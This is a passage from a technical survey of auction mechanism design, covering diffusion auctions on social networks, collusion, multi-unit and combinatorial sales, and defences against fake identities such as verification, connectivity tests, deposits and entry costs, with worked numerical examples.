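The seller's expected revenue is the first buyer's extra charge, ½x². When the buyers form a line, nobody is outside the first buyer's branch, so the seller earns nothing, as under IDM. If the first buyer is not critical to the highest bidder, revenue is ½v*².

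At most one of the seller's contacts can be critical to the highest bidder, or be the highest bidder herself. With k contacts in a random order, the chance that this contact comes first is at most 1/k. Expected revenue is therefore at least

$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)\frac{v^{*2}}{2}.$$

For the example network, this gives 0.2025, slightly below the actual 0.225. With ten contacts and a best value equal to the highest permitted bid, the seller would earn at least 45% of that value on average. But average revenue cannot exceed half the highest permitted bid, however many competing buyers there are.

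### Results that hold only on average

An honest buyer can lose money in an individual sale. Suppose the order on the example network is d, a, b, c. Buyer d pays the extra charge of 40.5. She has a 40% chance of keeping the item, which is worth 30 to her, in which case she loses 10.5. If b wins, d receives 40 and loses 0.5. She profits only if c wins and pays 70. Her expected gain is 7.5, but she loses money 60% of the time.

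Zhang and colleagues fix this by spreading the extra charge over the possible outcomes. If d keeps the item, she pays 11.25, and if someone else buys it, the seller takes the proceeds. The average charge is still 40.5, and d never makes a loss.

Honest bidding also depends on how buyers feel about risk. In the order a, d, b, c, an honest c has a 40% chance of gaining 20. If she bid 100 instead of 90, she would have a 50% chance of gaining 15. Her expected gain would fall from 8 to 7.5, but a cautious buyer might prefer the better odds.

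Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers are *risk neutral*, meaning they care only about their expected gain. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) calls a mechanism *truthful in expectation* if honesty maximises a bidder's expected gain, and *universally truthful* if honesty is best even for a bidder who knows the outcome of the draw in advance. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) notes that truthfulness in expectation, the weaker property, makes honesty a dominant strategy only for people who maximise their expected value.

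An organiser can often remove this dependence by changing the payments. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) proves that any allocation rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy for risk-neutral participants can also do so for risk-averse ones, with suitable payments. For *f*-PDM, the organiser can simply charge the random price t instead of its average. She collects t from the first buyer whenever t is at most x, which gives the same expected charge of ½x². If a comes first on the example network, in the original units, the results are:

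| Price drawn | Who gets the item | Who ends up with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | a, who pays t | the seller |
| 20 to 30 | d, who pays t | the seller |
| 30 to 50 | b or c, who pays t | a |
| 50 to 90 | c, who pays t | a |
| 90 to 100 | a, for free | nobody |

No honest buyer makes a loss, and the seller never pays anyone. Nobody would want to change her report even if she knew the price and the order in advance. But the buyers need a way to check that the draw was fair, because the seller would earn more by choosing t herself.

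### Collusion

Real buyers can also coordinate, and Zhang and colleagues show that this easily defeats earlier mechanisms. In their example, the seller has two contacts who each value the item at 0.1. The contacts know each other, and both know a third buyer, who values it at 1. Under IDM, the third buyer wins and pays 0.1, and the contacts get nothing. If one contact stays away, the other becomes critical to the third buyer and wins the item for free.

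The ordinary *f*-PDM is also vulnerable. If everyone is honest, the first contact in line expects 0.505 from keeping or reselling the item, but she pays an extra charge of 0.5 because the third buyer could have heard of the sale from the other contact. The two contacts together gain 0.005. If one of them stays away, nobody is left outside the other's branch, so the other pays no extra charge and the pair gains 0.505 at the seller's expense.

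Zhang and colleagues prevent this by changing whose bids count towards the extra charge. The organiser removes the seller from the network and ignores the bids of everyone still connected to the first buyer, even through people the first buyer did not invite. In the example, all three buyers are still connected, so there is no extra charge whether or not both contacts take part.

This protection reduces the seller's revenue, and in a well-connected social network she should expect to give the item away. Her expected revenue in the example is zero, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary version when everyone is honest. On the original example network, the change doesn't reduce revenue, because a, b and c have no links to d. But if d also invited c, all four buyers would be connected, and expected revenue would fall from 40.5 to zero.

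Zhang and colleagues prove that *f*-PDM with this change and a breadth-first order is *collusion-proof*. A connected group whose members all value the item equally cannot increase its total expected gain by misreporting.

Buyers a and d have no link in the example network, so the definition does not cover a deal between them. If both are honest, together they expect to gain 24. If d stays away, a always comes first and pays no extra charge, so a expects to gain 44.5. Buyer a could pay d 10 to stay away and still be better off, and the seller would earn nothing.

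The second condition does not cover another kind of deal. Suppose a and c are the only buyers, with values of 0.2 and 0.9. If both bid honestly, they gain 0.69 in total on average. If a bids 0, c bids 1, and a returns c's payment, c always gets the item and they share 0.9. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the pair is a single entity with one agreed value, so this does not count as a failure. For cases where the organiser already knows who belongs to which group, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing every member's bid with the highest bid in the group.

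Goldberg and Hartline study a stronger requirement, that no group can increase its total gain, even if its members have different values and can pay one another. They consider auctions with a fixed list of participants and no payments to losers. Applying the requirement only to groups of two already forces the organiser to offer each participant a price, possibly random, that does not depend on anyone's bid.

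With a single item, such an auction cannot guarantee any fixed share of the maximum welfare. Suppose it guaranteed half. If only one of three buyers wanted the item, she would have to win at least half the time. The others' bids cannot affect her chances, so if all three wanted it equally, each would have to win at least half the time, and their chances would add up to at least 150%. Goldberg and Hartline get better results by allowing a small chance that collusion succeeds, but that chance is small only when the organiser sells many more units than there are colluders.

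## Selling several items through invitations

A seller with several identical items can't reuse IDM unchanged, because a losing buyer's invitations can change who wins the other items. With one item, a buyer who loses to a higher bid elsewhere in the network would still lose to it if she invited fewer people. With three items, a newcomer's bid can push a weak buyer in another branch out of the winning group. The freed item may go to someone ahead of the inviter, in which case the inviter would have done better by not inviting the newcomer.

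### How two early mechanisms failed

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues proposed GIDM, a version of IDM for buyers who each want one item. It sends items into each branch according to how many of the highest bidders the branch contains, and some buyers along the way can keep one. Its proof of incentive compatibility assumed that withholding an invitation never helps a buyer because it cannot increase the number of items sent towards them.

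Takanashi and colleagues disproved this in 2019 with a four-item example. A buyer who withholds invitations reduces the number of items sent into her part of the network from four to three. This raises the price for a buyer ahead of her, who then passes an item on to her instead of keeping it.

*Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network* (2019) proposed another mechanism, DNA-MU, which considers buyers in order of their distance from the seller. When k items are left, a buyer's threshold is the k-th highest bid among people who are outside her branch and have not yet won. If her bid is at least the threshold, she wins an item and pays the threshold.

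DNA-MU fails on the same four-item example, as Liu, Lian and Zhao (2022), in *Diffusion Multi-unit Auctions with Diminishing Marginal Utility Buyers*, show. Fang and colleagues credit the discovery to an unpublished manuscript by Guo, Hao and Li. Guo and colleagues later gave a smaller example with three items. The seller knows A and B, B knows C and F, C knows D, and D knows H, who values an item at 5. DNA-MU produces these results:

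| Buyer, in order | Value | Threshold if D invites H | Result | Threshold if D keeps quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | loses | 4 | wins, pays 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | wins, pays 0 | 0 | wins, pays 0 |
| F | 6 | 5 | wins, pays 5 | 7 | loses |
| C | 4 | 4 | wins, pays 4 | 6 | loses |
| D | 7 | no items left | loses | 6 | wins, pays 6 |

D gains 1 by not inviting H. If D invites H, H's bid raises A's threshold above A's value, so A loses and two items remain when F's turn comes. F then needs only one of the two highest remaining bids to win an item. Without H, A wins, only one item remains, and D's bid of 7 keeps F from getting it.

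This violates the condition that a buyer's payment for winning must not rise when she invites more people. D can win for 6 if she invites nobody, but she cannot win at any bid if she invites H. Guo and colleagues prove that DNA-MU has this fault whenever the seller has three or more items.

### Two direct repairs

Guo and colleagues' own repair, DNA-MU-R, uses the original number of items to calculate every threshold and includes earlier winners' bids. Each winner pays the lowest bid with which she would still have won. D's invitations now don't affect her own threshold and can only raise the thresholds of people ahead of her, which leaves more items for her. In the example, B, F and C win if D invites H, and A, B and F win if she does not, so D gets nothing either way.

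However, DNA-MU-R can be manipulated with fake identities. If D invents three contacts who each bid 1,000, A and F face thresholds of 1,000 and lose. B and C still win, and D buys the last item for 4, gaining 3.

An organiser who insists on efficiency can improve on ordinary VCG. Suppose the seller in the example network has two items. VCG gives them to b and c, who pay 30 each. Without a's branch, total value would fall from 140 to 30, so a receives 110 and the seller loses 50. But a wants only one item, so she could get at most one by inviting nobody.

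Guo and colleagues' VCG-RM pays her only enough to make up for that. With k items, a losing buyer receives the k-th highest bid overall minus the k-th highest bid outside her branch. In this example, a receives 50 and the seller keeps 10. VCG-RM is efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational, and it never earns the seller less than VCG. With one item, it is identical to VCG, so it can still run a deficit. It also rewards fake identities. If a bids zero and adds a second account between herself and her contacts, each account receives 50.

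### Confining competition to layers

Liu and colleagues designed the LDM-Tree mechanism for tree-shaped networks. It allocates items one layer at a time, where a layer is everyone at the same distance from the seller. Before allocating items to a layer, it removes people further out who might gain by manipulating that layer's result. Items that the layer does not win pass to the next layer. Losing buyers can receive rewards.

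As Fang and colleagues describe it, the mechanism removes all contacts of each layer member who have further contacts themselves. It also removes the member's highest-bidding other contacts, until the total removed for that member is m + μ. Here m is the number of items, and μ is an upper limit on how many of one buyer's contacts have further contacts. They object that the seller may not know such features of the network in advance.

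On the example network, μ can be zero because b and c know nobody else. With one item, the mechanism removes only c when it considers the first layer, so c pays 50 and a receives 20, as under IDM. The attack on IDM also works here, and a can raise its reward to 59 with a fake bid of 89. If the seller had to allow for μ = 1, the mechanism would remove both b and c, and d would win for 20. With two items, the mechanism removes both b and c even when μ is zero, so a and d win for free. Welfare is then 50 instead of 140, no better than in an auction among the seller's contacts.

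LDM-Tree also handles buyers who want several items, provided each additional item is worth no more to them than the last. These buyers are harder to handle because they can get the effect of an invitation by claiming to want another item. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a buyer under DNA-MU would benefit from inviting someone with a value of 5, but she can get the same benefit by claiming that a second item is worth 5 to her.

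### Exploring the network step by step

Fang and colleagues' mechanism, MUDAN, brings people into the auction gradually and pays no rewards. It starts with the seller's contacts and repeats these steps until it has sold every item:

1. Among the people explored so far who have not won, keep as candidates those with the m′ highest bids, where m′ is the number of items left.
2. Exclude everyone else, bring in the people they invited, and update the list of candidates until it stops changing.
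3. Give an item to the candidate who invited the most people. She pays the highest bid among the non-winners who are not candidates, or nothing if there are none.
4. Bring in the winner's contacts.

A buyer's contacts enter the auction only after she has won or can no longer win, so they never compete with her. Inviting more people can only move her forward in the queue.

With two items on the example network, a and d are the candidates at first. Buyer a has invited two people and d has invited nobody, so a wins the first item and pays nothing. Then b and c enter, and c wins the second item and pays 50. Welfare is 110 and revenue is 50.

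MUDAN is incentive compatible, individually rational and non-deficit, and it never leaves an item unsold while some buyers have none. Its welfare is at least 1/m of the maximum among the buyers it explores. Fang and colleagues prove that no incentive compatible auction without rewards can guarantee a larger share if it must sell every item.

The restriction to explored buyers matters because MUDAN never reaches anyone who can be reached only through the last winner. If a seller with one item has a single contact, who values the item at 1 and knows someone who values it at 100, the contact wins for free. The result is fully efficient among explored buyers, although welfare is 1% of what it could have been.

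Results on real networks look much better. Fang and colleagues simulated a version that handles buyers who want several items by treating each buyer as a chain of single-item buyers. They used networks of 1,005 to 4,039 members from Facebook, Hamsterster and an e-mail system. When this version gave priority to buyers who would bring in the most unexplored people, welfare was at most 12% below the maximum, compared with 62% to 75% below for LDM-Tree.

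These simulations include no fake accounts, although MUDAN's priority rule rewards buyers for creating them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a buyer can move up the queue by inventing contacts who bid zero. In the two-item example, d needs three fake contacts to overtake a. She then wins an item for free, and a gets the other for free before b and c can enter. Welfare falls from 110 to 50 and revenue from 50 to zero.

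### Drawing several winners at random

Zhang and colleagues' single-item lottery is not incentive compatible when it is run once per item. In their example, the seller has two items and two contacts, with values of 1 and 0. The first contact knows a third buyer, whose value is also 1. If the first contact bids her true value, she always wins in the first round, and her expected gain is 3/4. If she bids 1/2, her expected gain rises to 31/32. She sometimes loses the first item to the third buyer, but she may then receive that buyer's payment and can still win the second item.

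Their multi-unit probabilistic diffusion mechanism (MUPDM) therefore holds a separate lottery for each of the m items. It puts the seller's contacts in random order, and the first m each head a line. Working outwards from the seller, it adds everyone else to the end of a randomly chosen line, then runs the single-item lottery on each line. The head of each line pays the usual extra charge, based on the bids in her line from outside her branch.

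MUPDM is incentive compatible, individually rational and non-deficit. If the seller has at least m contacts, it also guarantees a share of the maximum welfare among *all* buyers. Let V be the sum of the m highest values, with the highest permitted bid counted as 1. Choosing the best allowance δ in Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives

$$E[\text{welfare}]\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac1e\right)\frac{V^2}{2m}.$$

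The guaranteed share is about 32% when the m highest-value buyers all value an item at the highest permitted bid, and it falls proportionally as their average value falls. A seller with fewer contacts than items sells only as many items as she has contacts.

Fake names can help a buyer get into a better line. If d's value were 90, b could win only in a's line. Her chance of getting at least one name into that line is 50% with one name and 75% with two.

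The Sybil-proof version, SP-MUPDM, prevents this by putting possible fake identities in the same line as their possible owner. If every shortest route from the seller to one buyer passes through another buyer, both go in the same line. Everyone else outside the first m contacts joins a random line, as before.

The mechanism loses the welfare guarantee. Suppose ten contacts each value an item at 0, and one of them is the only link to ten buyers who each value it at 100. Those ten buyers all join the same line, so at most one can win, and welfare is at most a tenth of the maximum. In the example network, b and c always join a's line, and d is alone in hers.

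With two items, honest bids and a highest permitted bid of 100, the mechanisms give these results on the example network:

| Mechanism | Winners | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | b and c | 140 | −50 |
| VCG-RM | b and c | 140 | 10 |
| DNA-MU-R | a, and whichever of b and c comes first | 70 or 110 | 30 |
| LDM-Tree | a and d | 50 | 0 |
| MUDAN | a and c | 110 | 50 |
| MUPDM | random | 93.25 on average | 23.38 on average |
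| SP-MUPDM | random | 93 on average | 0 |

### Bundles of different goods

When the goods differ, a buyer can imitate invited contacts even more easily, by adding their valuations for various bundles to her own. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial Diffusion Auction Design*, avoid this by dividing the sale into auctions that each treat a bundle as a single item. Their framework has three stages:

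1. Use the invitations, but not the bids, to divide some of the buyers into *distributors* and *non-trading bidders*. One such rule makes distributors of the half of the seller's contacts who invite the most people. The rest become non-trading bidders, and the rule then divides their contacts in the same way.
2. Use the non-trading bidders' bids to set a price and a higher, fixed resale revenue for each bundle. Assign each distributor a bundle to resell and a reserve bundle that she may keep if the resale fails.
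3. Let each distributor auction her resale bundle within her own branch, using a single-item diffusion auction. The sale goes ahead only if it raises at least the fixed resale revenue.

With a suitable single-item auction, the mechanism is incentive compatible, individually rational and non-deficit, and people who win nothing can still earn money. But Li, Cao and colleagues do not prove a lower limit on welfare. Non-trading bidders can never buy, whatever their values, and each bundle can reach only one distributor's branch. On the example network, a would be a distributor and d a non-trading bidder, so d could not get a bundle even if she valued it at 1,000. She could become a distributor by inventing three contacts, so this way of choosing distributors also encourages fake names.

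Guo and colleagues propose another mechanism for buyers who each want one publicly known bundle. It ranks bids by value divided by the square root of the number of goods in the bundle, then goes down the list and accepts each bid that does not overlap with one already accepted. With k goods for sale, this achieves at least 1/√k of the maximum welfare when reports are honest. They also conclude that their payment rule makes the mechanism incentive compatible and individually rational, but their proof assumes that extra invitations can only make it harder for the inviter to win.

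When bidders want bundles, an invited bidder can also keep the inviter's rival from winning. Suppose X values good B at 1, Y values A and B together at 12, and X invites Z, who values A at 10. Z ranks first and takes A, so Y can no longer get both goods and X wins B. Under the payment rule, X pays what she would have had to bid to win B without inviting anyone, which is about 8.49 for a good she values at 1.

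### When each transaction has a cost

In some markets, intermediaries connect buyers and sellers but do not want the goods themselves, and each sale through them has a cost. Li, Hao and Zhao (2024) study such markets with several identical items in *Extended Abstract of Diffusion Auction Design with Transaction Costs*. They assume that everyone knows the costs, but that each intermediary's contacts are known only to her.

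VCG can again run a deficit. Suppose a is an intermediary in the example network, the seller has one item, and any sale through a costs the seller 10. Buyer c wins and pays 50. Welfare after costs is 80 with a and 30 without her, so a receives 50. The two payments cancel, and the seller loses the 10 that the sale costs.

Li and colleagues argue that VCG overpays intermediaries because it pays them to bid honestly as well as to pass on the news, although they make no bids. They propose two ways to pay less:

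- *Payment scaling* multiplies the welfare figures used to calculate an intermediary's reward by fractions between 0 and 1. Halving them cuts a's reward to 25, and the seller earns 15.
- *Payment pruning* leaves out some of an intermediary's connections when calculating what she adds. Without c, the best sale through a would be to b, for a welfare of 40 after costs. She receives 40 − 30 = 10, and the seller earns 30.

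Their *critical neighbourhood auction* combines the two. It is efficient, incentive compatible, individually rational and non-deficit, and it never earns less than VCG with or without the intermediaries. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for diffusion auctions, because an intermediary has no private value for the item, so the seller does not have to pay her as if she might have wanted to keep it.

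An intermediary can still increase its reward by inventing buyers. If a invents a buyer who bids 89, then under pruning c pays 89 and a receives 49, while the seller still earns 30.

All the mechanisms in the following table except GIDM and DNA-MU are incentive compatible, and all are individually rational:

| Setting | Mechanism | Other guarantees | Resists fake names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items, one per buyer | GIDM and DNA-MU | non-deficit, but withholding invitations can pay | no |
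| Identical items, one per buyer | VCG-RM | efficient, but can run a deficit | no |
| Identical items, one per buyer | DNA-MU-R | non-deficit | no |
| Identical items on a tree, several per buyer | LDM-Tree | non-deficit | no |
| Identical items, one or several per buyer | MUDAN and its extension | non-deficit, 1/m of the maximum welfare among explored buyers | no |
| Identical items, one per buyer | MUPDM | non-deficit, a share of the maximum welfare that depends on the highest values | no |
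| Identical items, one per buyer | SP-MUPDM | non-deficit | yes |
| Bundles of different goods | Li, Cao and colleagues' framework | non-deficit | not by design, and ranking by contacts invites them |
| Identical items sold through intermediaries at a known cost | Critical neighbourhood auction | efficient and non-deficit | no |

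## Limiting fake identities by verification, trusted accounts and deposits

SP-MUPDM can withstand any number of fake names, but it lacks the welfare guarantee of the version that is vulnerable to them. An organiser may be able to avoid giving up such a guarantee by making fake names rarer or less useful, and then running an auction designed for real names.

The obvious way to limit fake identities is to make everyone prove who they are, but Conitzer and Yokoo argue that this would doom most internet-based applications because users are extremely reluctant to hand over identifying information. Less demanding barriers include puzzles that are hard for computers to solve and limits on the number of accounts per internet address. These stop someone from opening thousands of accounts, but not from opening two by hand, which is enough for most attacks on VCG.

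### Checking only some of the names

Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed a middle ground in which the organiser looks at the bids before deciding whom to check:

1. Collect the bids and work out the result.
2. Find every set of two or more names that would have earned a single owner more than she could have earned with one name.
3. Ask at least two names in each of these sets for proof of identity.
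4. Remove any name that does not answer, and start again with the rest.

A participant with several names can verify only one of them, because the organiser would notice the same person verifying twice. If the organiser checked only one name in a profitable set, the participant could verify it and keep her gain. Checking two names forces her to give up at least one.

In the two-good VCG example, 1a and 1b each bid 7 for a different good, and bidder 2 bids 12 for the pair. If one person owned both 1a and 1b, she would save 2 by using two names instead of one, so the organiser asks both to verify their identities. A single owner can verify only one name, such as 1a. The organiser then removes 1b, bidder 2 wins both goods, and the owner gets nothing, whereas she would have gained 2 with one honest bid. If 1a and 1b are two people, both can verify their identities, and they pay 5 each. The organiser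 never needs to check bidder 2, because that bid could only have raised the prices for 1a and 1b.

The check also works against a bidder who plans to abandon a name after the auction. In the example where bidder 3 used a fake bid for A to get B for free, the organiser would request proof for both of her names. If she provided it only for the name she used to bid on B, the organiser would remove the other name before anyone paid, and B would cost her $60.

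The amount of checking depends on the mechanism. If the seller in the example network uses VCG and knows that her own contacts are genuine, she only needs to check a and c. In general, she can limit her checks to the winner's critical sequence, however many people bid. Under IDM, she would have to check a and b instead, because a's reward depends on b's losing bid. In a majority vote that ends 60 to 40, Conitzer and Yokoo's rule requires checking 41 of the 60 winning votes.

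Verification does not remove VCG's deficit, and honest people may refuse to identify themselves. If 1b were a real person who refused, bidder 2 would win both goods. Welfare would fall from 14 to 12, and 1a would lose even though she had cooperated. On a network, removing participant a would also cut off b and c. Verification fails if a bidder can forge documents or persuade a friend to answer for her second identity.

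### Excluding poorly connected accounts

An organiser who can see a social network may be able to limit fake accounts without asking anyone for documents. In *False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks*, Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues (2010) exclude accounts that could be disconnected from the trusted accounts by removing only a few other accounts. A set of accounts whose removal breaks every route between an account and the trusted ones is called a *vertex cut*.

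The method assumes that a user can link her fake accounts to one another and to her real account, but not to anyone else's. Removing her real account would therefore disconnect her fakes from the trusted accounts, which makes it a vertex cut of size 1. If up to k users might conspire, the organiser excludes every account that a cut of size k or less separates from the trusted ones. Equivalently, an account can stay only if at least k + 1 routes lead to it from different trusted accounts and share no account except the one they lead to. The cut can include trusted accounts, because "trusted" means only that an account belongs to a real person, who could still create fakes.

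Suppose the organiser trusts T1, T2 and T3, and the network contains five other accounts:

| Account | Linked to | Owner | Result for k = 1 | Result for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | T1, T2, Q, G | a real person | stays | excluded in the second round |
| Q | T3, P, F, G | a real person | stays | excluded |
| R | T3 | a real person | excluded | excluded |
| F | Q | fake, created by Q | excluded | excluded |
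| G | P, Q | fake, created by P and Q together | stays | excluded |

With k = 1, the test catches F but also excludes R, a genuine member who knows only one other member. It misses G because G has one route through P and another through Q.

With k = 2, the test catches G, but it also excludes every genuine person outside the trusted group. P and T3 together separate Q from the trusted accounts, so the organiser excludes Q. P has three separate routes at first, but one goes through Q. When the organiser repeats the test without Q, P has only two left and is excluded too. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that the organiser has to repeat the test because a user could otherwise create fakes that fail it themselves but provide the extra routes that other accounts need to pass.

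Any account with k or fewer links fails automatically, because its own contacts form a cut. The test therefore tends to exclude new members and people with few friends. The organiser can let them in by verifying them individually, which also adds them to the list of trusted accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo note that a computer can efficiently find the smallest set of accounts the organiser must verify so that nobody is excluded.

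The assumption about links is fragile because people accept requests from strangers. If R accepted a request from F, both would pass the test for k = 1, since each would have one route through T3 and another through Q. R would therefore benefit from befriending a fake account.

The organiser also needs to learn the network from a source other than the auction. Otherwise, a buyer could get a rival excluded by not inviting her. Even on an established social network, P could get Q excluded under k = 1 by removing her links to Q and G before the auction.

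The mistakes such a test makes are hard to count. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that methods for identifying fake accounts on blockchains are hard to validate because the true owners are unknown.

An organiser could give suspicious accounts less weight instead of excluding them. *False-name-proof recommendations in social networks* (Brill, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) does this for recommendations and requires that one user's fake accounts never reduce another user's weight. It shows that no mechanism with this property is best on every network. Weighting suits ratings better than auctions, where a bidder either receives an item or doesn't.

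### Making bidders deposit their budgets

Deposits limit what a bidder's identities can do in total, without revealing who owns them. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proves that this limit is enough to make one well-known auction Sybil-proof.

The *adaptive clinching auction*, which Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan introduced in 2008, sells a divisible good to bidders with limited budgets. Each bidder declares her value per unit and her budget. The price rises from zero, and until it reaches her value, she demands as much as her remaining budget can buy. When the other bidders' combined demand falls below the remaining supply, she buys, or *clinches*, the difference at the current price.

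Suppose one unit is for sale. Bidder A values it at 10 and has a budget of 6, while bidder B values it at 4 and has a budget of 3. If A uses one name, the auction goes as follows:

1. Until the price reaches 3, each bidder could afford the whole unit, so nobody clinches anything.
2. Between 3 and 4, B can no longer afford the whole unit. A gradually clinches what B cannot buy, which comes to a quarter of a unit for a total of about 0.86.
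3. At 4, B drops out. A buys the remaining three-quarters for 3.

A pays about 3.86 in total. If she instead enters under two names, each with a budget of 3, neither name clinches anything before the price reaches 4, because the other name and B together can still afford the whole unit. When B drops out, each name can afford three-quarters of a unit, so the other clinches only a quarter. The two names pay 2 for half the unit. They then compete for the other half as the price rises from 4 to 10, and pay another 3.20. A again gets the whole unit, but pays 5.20.

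Under each name, a bidder clinches only what the other participants, including her own other names, cannot afford. Zhang and colleagues show that a bidder never gains by splitting, however many names she uses and whatever values she declares, provided that the declared budgets add up to no more than her real one. They conjectured this result, and an AI system proved it.

Deposits enforce this condition. Before the auction, a bidder must deposit the whole budget she declares under each name, and the organiser holds the money until the end. She cannot use the same money for two names, so her declared budgets cannot total more than she has. The organiser does not need to know which names belong to the same bidder.

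The auction is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no further trade could make one bidder better off without making another worse off. But it doesn't necessarily maximize welfare, because the bidder who values the good most may run out of money. If A and B each had a budget of 1, A would spend all of it on about 0.53 units, and B would get the other 0.47 for 0.75.

### What happens when budgets can be overstated

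In that last example, B could gain by declaring a budget of 1.2. She would then clinch some of the good earlier, at lower prices, and end up with 0.55 units for about 0.89. Her gain would rise from 1.13 to 1.32. She could pay the 0.89 from her real budget of 1, so an organiser who only checked whether winners paid their bills would not notice the false declaration. Requiring a deposit of the declared budget prevents this because B does not have 1.2.

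She might borrow it, however. Zhang and colleagues warn about *flash loans*, which let a blockchain user borrow and repay money within a single transaction. They recommend collecting deposits in one block of transactions and settling the auction in a later one, so that no flash loan can cover both. But an ordinary loan of 0.2 that lasted until settlement would still work, and B would profit if borrowing cost her less than about 0.19.

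Zhang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for *automated market makers*, programs that hold a pool of two assets and trade them at prices set by a formula. They consider the most common type, which keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If traders can overstate their budgets, no deterministic mechanism for this type can at once be individually rational, settle exactly with the pool, leave no worthwhile trades of certain kinds undone, and make honesty a dominant strategy.

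The proof uses a pool with one unit of each asset and two traders. The first values a unit at 4 and can spend 1. The second values it at about 2.04 and can spend about 0.04. If the first declares a budget of 4, any such mechanism charges her exactly 1 for half a unit, so she gains 1, which is the most the two traders could gain in total. If the second declares a budget of 4 instead, she must also gain something, and she pays no more than she can afford. To make honesty worthwhile for both, the mechanism would have to give them a total gain of more than 1, which is impossible. Neither trader uses a fake name, so preventing fake names alone would not solve the problem.

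Deposits are much less useful for protecting VCG. In the two-good example, one name bidding 14 requires the same total deposit as two names bidding 7 each. If bidder 1 has only 14, deposits prevent the more profitable attack with two bids of 12, but not the basic attack with two bids of 7. On the example network, a's fake names can bid zero, so they need no deposit. Deposits do prevent d from placing a fake winning bid of 1,000 unless she can raise that much.

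Deposits also discourage the withdrawal attack that Guo and Conitzer study. If bidder 3 had deposited the amount of her bids, the organiser could keep the $40 owed under the name she abandoned, more than the $20 B is worth to her.

### What a fake name would have to cost

An organiser can also try to make extra names more expensive than they are worth. The break-even cost is the extra gain from an attack divided by the number of extra names it needs:

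| Attack | Gain if honest | Break-even cost per extra name |
|---|---|---|
| VCG with two goods, two bids of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VCG with two goods, two bids of 9 | 2 | 6 |
| VCG with two goods, two bids of 12 | 2 | 12 |
| VCG on the example network, any number of names that bid low | 60 | 60 |
| IDM on the example network, one fake bid of 89 | 20 | 39 |

In the two-good example, a cost just above 2 deters bidder 1 from splitting her honest bid, but she could still profit by bidding more aggressively. On the network, participant a would gain 1 from each extra name at a cost of 59, and could add as many as she liked, but she would lose 1 on each at a cost of 61.

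These figures depend on bids that the organiser does not know in advance. If c valued the item at 900 instead of 90, each of a's names would earn 870. The organiser must therefore base the cost of a name on the highest plausible value. A name may also be useful in later auctions, and one that costs 60 and lasts for ten auctions costs only 6 per auction.

Honest participants would also have to pay an entry fee, because the organiser cannot tell which name is someone's first and has to charge for all of them. In the two-good example, a fee just above 2 would leave an honest bidder 1 with a loss. On the network, a fee of 61 would drive away c, who gains only 40 by taking part, and even a would be better off staying out.

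An organiser can design rules that make each extra name less valuable instead of raising its cost. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) show that even a small cost can avoid some impossibility results for voting. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, a tied vote gives each option a 50% chance of winning, and each additional vote for an option raises its chance by one percentage point. If winning is worth 1 to a voter, an extra vote is worth at most 0.01, so any higher cost deters her from casting it. But an option that leads by 25 votes still loses a quarter of the time.

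In a large market, a single name may have so little influence that a low cost is enough. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies a mechanism called BRACE, in which participants exchange bundles of goods without using money. If one person controls k of the n names, Nag shows that extra names do not pay in a sufficiently large market when their total cost is at least

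$$k\,K\,n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}\;+\;C\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

The first term limits what the names can gain by misreporting individually. Its constant K depends on ε, a small positive number. The second term limits what they can gain by jointly moving prices. C is larger when prices react strongly to the reports, and when participants' gains react strongly to prices.

Dividing by k gives the required cost per name. Suppose K is 1, C is 10 and ε is small enough to ignore. The cost must then be at least 0.2 in a market with 100 names, but only 0.011 in one with 10,000.

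The formula does not make it safe for one person to own a large share of the names. Nag proves that the gain from coordinated misreporting disappears as the market grows if every owner's share shrinks towards zero. If someone keeps a fixed share, such as 10%, and can gain by changing the mix of reports, her gain does not disappear. In the extreme case, one owner adds so many names that the total amount promised exceeds the supply. If 100 units are available and each name is promised an expected amount of at least a tenth of a unit, this happens once there are more than 1,000 names, apart from a small tolerance that BRACE allows.

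These results assume that each mix of reports leads to a single set of prices, and that prices and participants' gains change smoothly with the reports. An organiser would also need to estimate K and C for her own market. A larger network does not make VCG safer in the same way. If the seller in the example network had another thousand contacts who valued the item at less than 30, each of a's fake names would still earn 60.
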